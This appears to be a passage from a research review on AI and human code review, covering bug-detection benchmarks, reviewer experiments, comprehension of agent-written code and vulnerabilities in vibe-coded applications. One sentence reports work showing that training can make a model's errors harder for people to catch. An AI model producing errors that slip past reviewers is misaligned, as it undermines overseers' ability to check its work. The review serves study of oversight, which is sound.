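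Automated reviewers can now explore a whole project and run its code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, tested them on CRBugBench, a collection of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged. People discovered the rest later, and the researchers traced each one back to the change that introduced it.

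The AI reviewer receives the project as it was at the time, along with the change and its description, but no indication that there is a bug to find. Three language models then judge by majority vote whether any of its top five comments identifies the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 did better on bugs that people had caught before merging (79.6%) than on those they had caught later (64.2%). Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

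Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further pull requests from two large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the project or evidence from running it. This difference explained only about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have done better on the open-source projects because their training data included some of that code, and perhaps its later fixes.

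Opus 5 commented on the file that contained the bug in 91.9% of cases but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 75%. These figures count all its comments, not just the top five. Models did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files.

CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the comments about other problems were correct. A tool that makes many false comments would waste reviewers' time and might lead them to ignore it.

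Finding a bug when allowed five comments is also easier than deciding whether to accept a change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested newer models on 55 wrong patches that passed a benchmark's original tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of them at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. The researchers chose patches with faults that were easy to miss, and for 32 of the 55, the written request may not have required the behaviour that stricter tests checked. The result is therefore better evidence that extra effort helps than of how often the model would be wrong in everyday use.

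*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI already uses automated review for every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, though a positive reaction doesn't show that a comment was correct or the review complete. Giving the model access to the whole project works significantly better than showing it only the changed lines. The summary of Trębacz's talk mentions over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

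### What a person and a tool miss together

In CRBugBench, people caught 50% of the bugs before merging because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught before merging and bugs they had caught later. The benchmark also omits bugs that nobody ever found, including any that an AI reviewer might have caught. It is therefore not a controlled comparison of people and AI, and the 50% figure doesn't show that AI reviewers now beat people.

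A more practical question is how many bugs would get past both a person and a tool. Suppose that the tool misses 28 of 100 bugs, like Opus 5, and that a person working alone misses 50. This 50 is an assumption and doesn't come from an experiment with the same bugs. The number that both miss is

bugs the tool misses × share of those bugs that the person also misses

If the person and the tool miss bugs independently, the person misses half of the 28 bugs the tool missed, so 14 get through. If the person misses every bug the tool misses, all 28 get through, and the person's review adds nothing to bug detection.

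| Share of the tool's misses that the person also misses | Bugs that get past both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent misses) | 14 |
| 64% (as in CRBugBench) | 18 |
| 90% | 25 |
| 100% | 28 |

The CRBugBench figure comes from combining the human reviews with those of Opus 5. By definition, people had caught all the bugs in one half of the benchmark and none in the other. Opus 5 missed 35.8% of the bugs that people had missed, so both missed 17.9% of all the bugs. This is somewhat more than the 14% expected by chance. However, the overlap depends on which bugs the researchers could find and include.

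People and models will probably miss some of the same bugs, because some bugs may be hard for both to see and the same misleading text can fool both. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a comment and the change description. A participant in the live programming experiment made much the same mistake with the comment about ties.

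If a person and a tool are good at finding different things, fewer than 14 bugs could get through. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and AI reviewers at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. An older comparison, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the comments people had made on the same pull requests, and that about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. This suggests that people and models find different things, but most review comments don't concern bugs.

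The calculation also assumes that people review just as well after seeing the tool's comments, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt. If reviewers look mainly at the code the tool comments on, they might find only a tenth of the bugs it missed, and 25 bugs would get through instead of 14.

Reviewers can also reject correct comments. If they wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 72 bugs that the tool found, another seven would get through, for a total of about 32, which is more than the tool missed by itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI suggestions, though many of those suggestions were wrong or unnecessary. Removing false comments was one way people helped in OpenAI's experiment.

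Showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own would keep the two reviews more independent. Tufano and colleagues recommend this, although they did not test it and expect it would not save time. Developers may also dislike it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of an AI review tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed a review at the start, and the other waited for developers to ask for help. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version would help them find more bugs, and neither version required them to finish their own review first.

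## Experience, security knowledge and review time

A tool may point to the right line, but the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Two experiments on human-written code provide a baseline. Developers did much better when told to look for vulnerabilities, but the researchers found no detectable effect of years of experience. The experiments on AI-generated code provide much weaker evidence about who reviews well, and none seems to have tested whether more time helps reviewers find more faults.

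### Before and after a warning

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to Java code for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The participants knew the researchers wanted to improve code review, but not that the study was about security.

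The change trusted user input without checking it. For 80 randomly chosen people, this left a database query open to SQL injection. The other 66 saw a version that accepted negative numbers. A fault of that kind could look like this:

```java
if (days > remaining)
    throw new IllegalArgumentException("Not enough days left");
remaining = remaining - days;
```

If somebody asks for −5 days of holiday, the request passes the check, and subtracting −5 adds five days to the balance.

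After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was or where. Participants could then look again, unless they thought they had already found it.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
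| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The 14 of 66 come to 21%, although the paper gives 18%. The share of developers who found the SQL injection was about three times as high in the first review. The paper describes them as seven times more likely to find it, but seven is the ratio of the odds.

Handling the input safely fixes both faults, so Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to how well known SQL injection is. Developers have seen the attack in textbooks and even in a popular web comic. But the experiment used only one example of each fault, and a reviewer can see the vulnerable query, whereas the other fault is a missing check. Code from an assistant or agent can also lack a check, like the profile function that never verified who had sent the request.

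The results almost separate reviewers who don't recognise a fault from those who aren't looking for it. Of the 28 people who missed the SQL injection at first, 46% found it after the warning, and most of these said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 13% of those who had missed the negative-number fault found it after the warning. Reviewers who still missed a fault blamed inattention more often than lack of knowledge when the researchers showed it to them, but a fault looks easier to find once somebody has pointed it out. Some of these reviewers had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability.

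The experiment doesn't separate the warning's effect from that of a second review, because nobody reviewed the code again without a warning. A second review alone may do little, since 76 people found the ordinary bug in the first review and nobody else found it in the second. But in the second review, they were looking for something different.

Even without a warning, these reviewers did much better on SQL injection than the professionals in the experiment with the deliberately insecure assistant, where only four of 30 wrote a safe query. People may find it easier to notice this fault in somebody else's code than to avoid it while getting their own code to work. The participants and tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that a separate review is worthwhile.

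### Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities

A second experiment avoided the problem of the second look by giving the instruction to some people and not to others. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, randomly divided 150 developers into four groups. All of them reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which registered users for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities:

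- When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password.
- The program protected stored passwords with the outdated method MD5.

One group received no security instruction. The second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a guide by OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on software security. The other had seven questions, all relevant to the code change.

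| | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Its headline claim that the instruction made detection eight times more likely is also a ratio of odds. Across both faults, people without the instruction made 12% of the possible detections and people with it made 54%, about four and a half times the rate. This is still one of the largest effects in any of these experiments, and the instruction was only a few sentences long.

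The only person who found the log fault without the instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. Some of the others assumed security was somebody else's job. One said they would expect a separate security assessment to deal with the cryptography.

The checklists did not improve on the plain instruction. But with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is more than 20 percentage points, so a checklist could still help or hurt noticeably. The participants' comments suggest that a checklist helps reviewers who overlook something, but not those who lack the knowledge to judge it. One reviewer hadn't noticed what the program wrote to the log until a checklist question prompted them to look again. Another thought MD5 was a good choice, and a question about weak algorithms doesn't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

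The study may overstate how effective the instruction would be at work. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 did not finish it. If those with little interest in security were more likely to quit after reading the instruction, the people who remained would have been unusually good at the task. The results also don't measure how many false alarms the instruction caused, because everyone reviewed code with vulnerabilities and only the two seeded ones were counted. Finally, each person read the instruction only once, and reviewers might soon stop reading it if it appeared on every pull request. These limitations probably don't explain the whole difference between 12% and 54%, but the benefit in everyday review could be much smaller.

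Reviewers seem to need reminding to consider security. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom worked on software where security mattered. Only nine mentioned security when asked what kinds of issues they looked for in a review, but 111 said they always considered it when later asked about it directly. The experimental results are much more consistent with the answers to the first question.

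People also seem to leave security out when they ask an AI system for code, as the professionals in earlier experiments did. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined real coding conversations with ChatGPT and found that users rarely asked about the code's security.

### Years of experience and security habits

Both experiments by Braz and colleagues also tested whether the people who found the vulnerabilities differed from those who didn't. Years of professional development and years of Java experience had no significant effect in either experiment. The most consistent predictor was whether people said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. It was significant in the 2021 experiment and for the log fault in the 2022 experiment, but not for the MD5 fault. People who reviewed code more often did better in 2021 but not in 2022.

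In the 2021 experiment, people who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection (p = 0.03), but courses had no significant effect in a model that controlled for their other characteristics. That model had 24 variables, and only 66 people had found a vulnerability in the first review, so it could easily have missed a real effect of training or experience.

The result for habits has a different weakness, because participants described their habits after the review. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers had also shown them both vulnerabilities by then. Someone who had just found a vulnerability might well describe themselves as a person who thinks about security.

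### Experience in the experiments on AI-generated code

The JavaScript experiment by Li and colleagues tested whether expertise changes how people use AI-generated code. The participants came from an online research site and had programmed for about four years on average. Each received one of five puzzles from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and had up to ten minutes to solve it alone. They then saw a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and could revise their own code.

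The researchers measured expertise by combining six answers about programming experience, JavaScript and the data structure that the puzzle required. They measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's, based on identical lines and similar structure. Participants with more expertise submitted slightly less similar code, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253). Comments increased similarity by about the same amount regardless of expertise (p = 0.922 for a difference). Only seven people left their own code unchanged after seeing ChatGPT's.

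Similarity is an imperfect measure of adoption, since an expert may independently write much the same solution as ChatGPT. A larger problem for studying review is that all of ChatGPT's solutions were correct. Suppose beginners adopt 80% of solutions whether or not they are correct, while experts adopt 80% of correct solutions and 20% of faulty ones. An experiment with only correct code would find no difference between the groups, even though the experts are much better at detecting faults. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether experts are more selective when the code contains errors.

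The Stanford experiment seems to offer more evidence that training and experience help. Across all five tasks, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer compared with those who had (p = 0.049), and people with more years of programming tended to do better (p = 0.059). But the effect of a class was not significant on any single task after correction, and on the C task the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

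The estimate for years of experience is especially fragile. Perry and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.73 without giving its unit. It can't sensibly be per year, because ten more years would then multiply the odds of a secure answer by more than 30 million, so they probably rescaled the variable. In that case, the two participants with over 40 years of experience strongly influence the result, because nobody else had more than 15. The analysis also combines people with and without the assistant, so it concerns writing secure code in general, not catching the assistant's mistakes.

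The table compares these results with others from earlier experiments.

| Characteristic | Experiment | What the researchers scored | Result | Value as evidence about detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | Perry and colleagues | Secure answers | Better with more years (p = 0.059) | Too small; 47 people, mostly students |
| Expertise | Li and colleagues | Similarity to correct AI code | No detectable effect | None; no faults to detect |
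| Experience and Python skill | Kaufman and Murali | Correct judgements of assertions | No detectable effect | Fair; 86 people, ten judgements each |
| Reviewer's seniority | Butler and colleagues | Ratings of code and author | Same bias against junior authors | None; detection not scored |
| Security class | Perry and colleagues | Secure answers | Better with a class (p = 0.049) | Too small |
| Security job | Oh and colleagues | Safe database query | 2 of 12 specialists, 2 of 18 others | Too small |
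| Use of AI tools | Kaufman and Murali | Correct judgements of assertions | No detectable effect | Fair |
| Attitude to AI | Li and colleagues | Similarity to correct AI code | No detectable effect | None; no faults to detect |

Only the experiment by Kaufman and Murali provides much evidence about how experience affects detection. If half of its participants were experienced and half were not, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between the two groups would be about 7 percentage points at best. The experiment therefore makes a very large advantage for experienced people unlikely, but only at judging assertions about short functions. Experience with a particular project could matter much more, and none of these experiments tested it.

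Familiarity with AI is also becoming harder to study. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, only about ten people never used AI to generate code, too few for a meaningful comparison with those who did. Future experiments will probably have to compare participants by how they use these tools, or by how often a tool has failed them.

### Whether more time helps

Reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, but the experiment did not measure whether they found more faults. Evidence on whether longer reviews find more vulnerabilities is mixed. In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues found no significant link between review time and finding the vulnerability. In their 2022 experiment, people who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log (p < 0.01), but not significantly more likely to notice the use of MD5.

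The two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because anyone who knows that MD5 is weak can recognise the name at a glance, whereas finding the log fault requires working out what the query contains and where it ends up.

If the researchers measured time in minutes, ten extra minutes were associated with about 50% higher odds of finding the log fault. Giving reviewers ten more minutes might not have this effect, because finding a fault can itself make a review longer. Suppose everyone reads a change for 20 minutes, half of them notice the fault, and those who do spend another five minutes confirming it and writing a comment. The people who found the fault would then have taken 25 minutes and the others 20, even if nobody would have found anything by reading for longer.

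Careful people may also take longer and find more faults without the extra time being the reason. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of people programming with and without an AI model, participants who were sceptical of the model's code said they checked it more deeply. Making trusting people spend longer on the same code wouldn't necessarily make them sceptical. Longer reviews can also go with finding less, since a reviewer who knows the subject may find a fault quickly while a confused one rereads the same function repeatedly.

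Sometimes a review takes longer because there is more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which an AI tool turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them only to the code's author. In the experiment Tufano and colleagues report in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who started from an automated review also took longer on average.

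By writing code faster, AI assistants could give people more time to check it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), programming took 91% longer without a language model than with one. The researchers watched 35 screen recordings to see whether people used the saved time to test more thoroughly, and found no obvious difference in how they checked their code. Participants in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* had more time left for checking when they used AI, and checked less often but for longer. People may therefore spend the saved time on checking, but a team can't assume they will.

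The best test of how much review time matters would randomly assign different time limits to reviewers of the same AI-generated code. No such experiment appears to exist. The experiments described so far often set a time limit, but gave everyone the same one. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch in a limited time, but they did not show how much a longer limit would have helped.

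Evidence from other software work suggests that tight time limits do some harm. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which manual testers found fewer faults under time pressure but worked more efficiently. In another experiment, people choosing software to buy under time pressure concentrated on higher-level topics and looked less at the details. If reviewers of AI-generated code do the same, the first faults they miss would probably be ones like the negative number of holidays, where the code looks reasonable until somebody tries an unusual value.

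## How well people understand code an agent wrote

Extra review time helps little if the reviewer can't follow the code. In two experiments from 2026, people who could hand programming work to an AI system scored lower on later tests of understanding. One tested students on a website they had just built with a coding agent, and the other tested programmers on a library they had just used with an AI assistant. Neither measured whether people missed more faults, but a third experiment, which used a chatbot, suggests they would miss somewhat more.

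### Why understanding matters for finding faults

A fault is a difference between what code does and what it should do, so a reviewer has to know both. Suppose that each player in a board game places two symbols per turn. This code switches players at the right time:

```javascript
symbolsPlaced = symbolsPlaced + 1;
if (symbolsPlaced % 2 === 0) {
    player = player === "A" ? "B" : "A";
}
```

The condition is true after every second symbol. Without it, players would alternate after each symbol, as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and a reviewer who didn't know the rule would see nothing wrong.

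In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers compared each change with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal.

*The role of comprehension in software inspection* (Dunsmore, 2000) reports two experiments that found a relationship between understanding code and finding defects, but could not establish its precise nature. The relationship probably depends on the fault, since recognising the use of MD5 takes less understanding of a program than noticing a missing rule.

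### An agent compared with a restricted chatbot

Kaufman and Murali's assertions tested how well people understood functions that the researchers had supplied. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) instead tested people on code that those people had just produced. They gave 54 computer science students, most of them postgraduates, 50 minutes to build the two-symbol game above as a website. The game had a five-by-five board, and a player won by filling a row or column.

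The researchers randomly assigned 27 students to use an agent that edited their files and summarised what it had done, and the students could accept or reject its edits. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and provided only syntax help and snippets of a few lines, so they had to write or assemble the program themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore compares students who delegated the code with students who wrote most of it with limited help from AI.

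Each student then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code. They could no longer see the code, except for short snippets in the questions. A language model adapted the questions to each student's code, and the researchers checked samples of the questions and found their quality similar for both groups.

| Question | Correct, agent | Correct, chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
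| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The agent group finished the website faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored about 67% on comprehension, compared with 84% for the chatbot group, if each kind of question counts equally.

The largest gap was in recognising their own code, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result is less relevant to review, because a reviewer has the code on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. The last two questions are closer to reviewing, since both showed the code. On these, the agent group was much worse at saying what a piece of code was for, but equally good at predicting the effect of a change.

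Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy. The margin of error for that comparison is also about 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. There is strong evidence from the experiment that students remembered the agent's code poorly, but the evidence that they reasoned about it poorly is more mixed.

The agent group also had more code to understand, with JavaScript files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group. Agent users with shorter files tended to score higher, so code length may explain some of the gap, although the gap remained when the researchers controlled for how complete each website was.

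### Extending the code without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their websites: a win for occupying all four corners, a colour for each player's symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot.

The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. They had started with more complete websites. The researchers estimated that the better starting code raised their scores by about 18 points and that their poorer understanding lowered them by about 20.

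Those two estimates are less reliable than the overall comparison. The researchers assigned the tools at random but not the level of understanding, and students who understood their code well may have been better programmers in ways that a background quiz didn't capture. The abstract's claim that agents "do not prepare users to extend their code" is fair if it means that the agent group's head start brought no clear benefit, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent group was worse at extending its code overall.

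In the chatbot group, students who did better on the background quiz built better websites. In the agent group, quiz scores made little difference to the websites, but students with higher scores still understood their code better. Working code is therefore weaker evidence that the developer understands it if an agent wrote it.

Students in the agent group reported understanding their code less well than students in the chatbot group did. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." The agent group still preferred the agent, and even the chatbot group rated working with an agent in future at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

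Students' ratings of their understanding matched their test scores fairly well, unlike the confidence ratings in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. People may be better at judging whether they understand a program as a whole than whether a particular answer is right. Asking authors how well they understand a change could therefore be useful, although these students had little reason to exaggerate.

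### Pasted prompts and accepted edits

Students who put less effort into prompting and checking generally understood less. Across the agent group, students copied requirements from the task description in about 79% of prompts. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element to change, averaged 74%. These groups overlap because most students used more than one approach.

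There was a similar pattern in how students accepted edits. The six who sometimes let edits through automatically, by sending another prompt without reviewing them, averaged 62%. The seven who sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. But those seven had also done better on the background quiz (71% compared with 60%), so they might have understood more regardless of how they accepted edits. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for quiz scores, but they call the analysis exploratory because it covers only 27 people.

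The six students who asked the agent to explain the code did not show better understanding. They averaged 64%, the lowest score for any style of prompting, although the paper's text says copying scored lowest. They may have asked because they were already confused.

### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Using AI could also make people worse at reviewing code they haven't seen yet, if it keeps them from learning how a library works. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this kind of learning with 52 Python programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. None had used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once, and they had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it.

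Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. All the participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

Participants then answered 14 questions about Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that had not (p = 0.010). The paper reports a 17% difference but also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could be small or very large. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not significant.

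The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find or diagnose errors, and smallest on the questions about reading code. Debugging is the closest of these skills to finding faults in review, but the researchers had not planned to compare question types.

They suggest that people learned to debug by making mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for those with the assistant. One error that taught something about Trio looked like this:

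```python
nursery.start_soon(countdown())  # error: passes the result of a call
nursery.start_soon(countdown)    # correct: passes the function itself
```

A developer who has had to fix the first line will probably recognise the mistake in other people's code, while one who pasted in the second may never have noticed that the missing brackets mattered.

### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups:

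| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
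| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This fits the idea that an assistant doesn't harm learning as long as people keep trying to understand the code. But the researchers randomised only access to the assistant. People chose how to use it, and those who understood Trio quickly could ask only about concepts, while those who were stuck kept sending error messages. Anthropic also states that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

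The groups are very small, and the highest score comes from two people. Students who asked for explanations in the website experiment also scored low, which is another reason not to assume that explanations solve the problem. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning how people use the assistant, for example by giving some people one that answers only conceptual questions.

Spending more time on the assistant's code did not by itself seem to help people understand it. People who retyped the code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

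Going back to check the code may be more useful. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. They completed more of the work with Copilot but understood the application no better (p = 0.59). Students with higher comprehension switched from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the others, though this is again only a correlation. The students also already knew the application when they started using Copilot, which could hide a loss of understanding.

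### From understanding to finding faults

Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin asked participants to find seeded faults in agent-written code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* ran a similar test, but with code produced using a chatbot. Its 35 participants wrote one short Java program themselves, produced another with a chatbot and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put faults into all three programs, using a ready-made solution for the third, and asked participants to find them.

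| | Own code | Code from the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per fault (model estimate) | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Marked faults that were false alarms | 2% | 3% | 13% |

Writing code themselves gave people an advantage over reading it for the first time, and writing it with the chatbot gave them about three fifths of that advantage. They took significantly longer per fault in the code written with the chatbot than in the code they wrote themselves (p = 0.043). Among people using the chatbot, those who kept more generated code or copied more of the task description into their prompts were also slower, but they chose to work that way, so these habits may not have caused the difference.

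Part of the advantage of having written the code came from memory. The researchers added the faults after participants had produced a working program, so participants could notice that a line had changed. Participants said they remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. When an agent makes a mistake in a real project, there may be no earlier correct version to remember, so this advantage could be smaller.

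People probably understand less of the code when they use an agent than when they use a chatbot, because they have less to do. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared the two modes of GitHub Copilot with 24 developers. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7%, while the developers went from actively collaborating to passively supervising.

People who direct an agent will therefore probably find fewer faults in its code than they would in similar code they wrote themselves. How many fewer is unknown, and a team shouldn't treat their check as equivalent to one by the person who wrote the code. People who learn a library mainly by delegating to AI may also be worse at spotting mistakes in later code that uses it, although Shen and Tamkin tested participants only minutes after the task.

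Delegating code to an agent affects reviewers less directly than it affects the author, because reviewers don't write the code either way. But reviewers often rely on the author to explain why the code works as it does, and an author who used an agent may not know. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts, concludes that review reveals these gaps in the author's understanding only if reviewers ask about reasoning and assumptions as well as checking what the code does.

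## Reviewing pull requests written by agents

Reviewing a coding agent's pull request is harder than most of the tasks in the experiments. Participants usually judged a short program or a single change, but an agent may edit dozens of files. It can keep working until the tests pass, and then it writes a fluent description of the result. The person who submits the request may never have read the code closely, so there may be no one who remembers why the code works as it does.

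Surveys and repository data show how developers cope with pull requests written by agents, but they don't measure how many faults developers catch. Advice on reviewing these pull requests therefore has to come mostly from experiments on other kinds of code.

### Larger changes, better descriptions

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 others. Some survey questions were about how reviewing had changed since developers began writing code with AI assistants or agents.

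| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

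Pull request descriptions have improved, but authors have more trouble explaining their changes. A good description used to be some evidence that the author understood the code, but an agent can now write one for an author who doesn't. Each of these comparisons relies on the memories of a few hundred people, and only about 9% of the developers invited to the survey took part.

Reviewers also have more code to review. Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. A developer who spent eight hours reviewing 20 pull requests would have 24 minutes for each. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, unaided developers spent an average of 42 minutes reviewing a program of at most 528 lines, and typically found half of the seeded issues.

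### Faults in agents' code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed (saved to the project's history). The researchers call this vibe coding. They ran a static analyser on the files before and after each commit to count new security warnings.

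Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. These warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. People may also give agents different kinds of work, so the rates don't show that an agent would do the same task less safely than a person.

The human rate may be artificially low, too. The rate for all commits was 0.13. If that figure covers the same commits, vibe coding produced at most about 6% of the added lines, despite making up 41% of the sessions. Some human-only commits must then have been very large, perhaps because they included copied libraries or generated files, which would add many lines but few warnings.

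At 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, a reviewer would see about one warning in every four 500-line pull requests. Most requests would contain none, so a reviewer who approved everything would usually seem to be right. In many of the review experiments, however, every participant saw faulty code.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied finished applications. They identified 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and picked 200 at random from the web applications that were publicly online. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports. After the researchers removed duplicates, tested whether an attacker could exploit each problem and had people review the rest, 1,186 vulnerabilities remained. The researchers found at least one in 91% of the applications and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities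 critical or high.

The 91% shows that vulnerabilities can reach the public when people leave most of the work to an agent. An audit this thorough would find vulnerabilities in many human-written applications too, so the figure isn't evidence that people would have done better.

The vulnerabilities included many failures of access control, where an application lets users see or change things they shouldn't. The fault is often a missing check, and reviewers in an earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues found a missing check much less often than a visible SQL injection. Static analysers also have trouble detecting these failures because they usually lack information about who should have access to what.

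### How much human review the record shows

Most pull requests written by agents on GitHub show no sign of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 such requests from reasonably popular projects. They also compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects where their dataset included both.

| | Agents' requests, all projects | Agents' requests, shared projects | People's requests, shared projects |
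|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Some human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per request | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The 16% figure reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. Within the shared projects, about 30% of all pull requests showed some human participation in review, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

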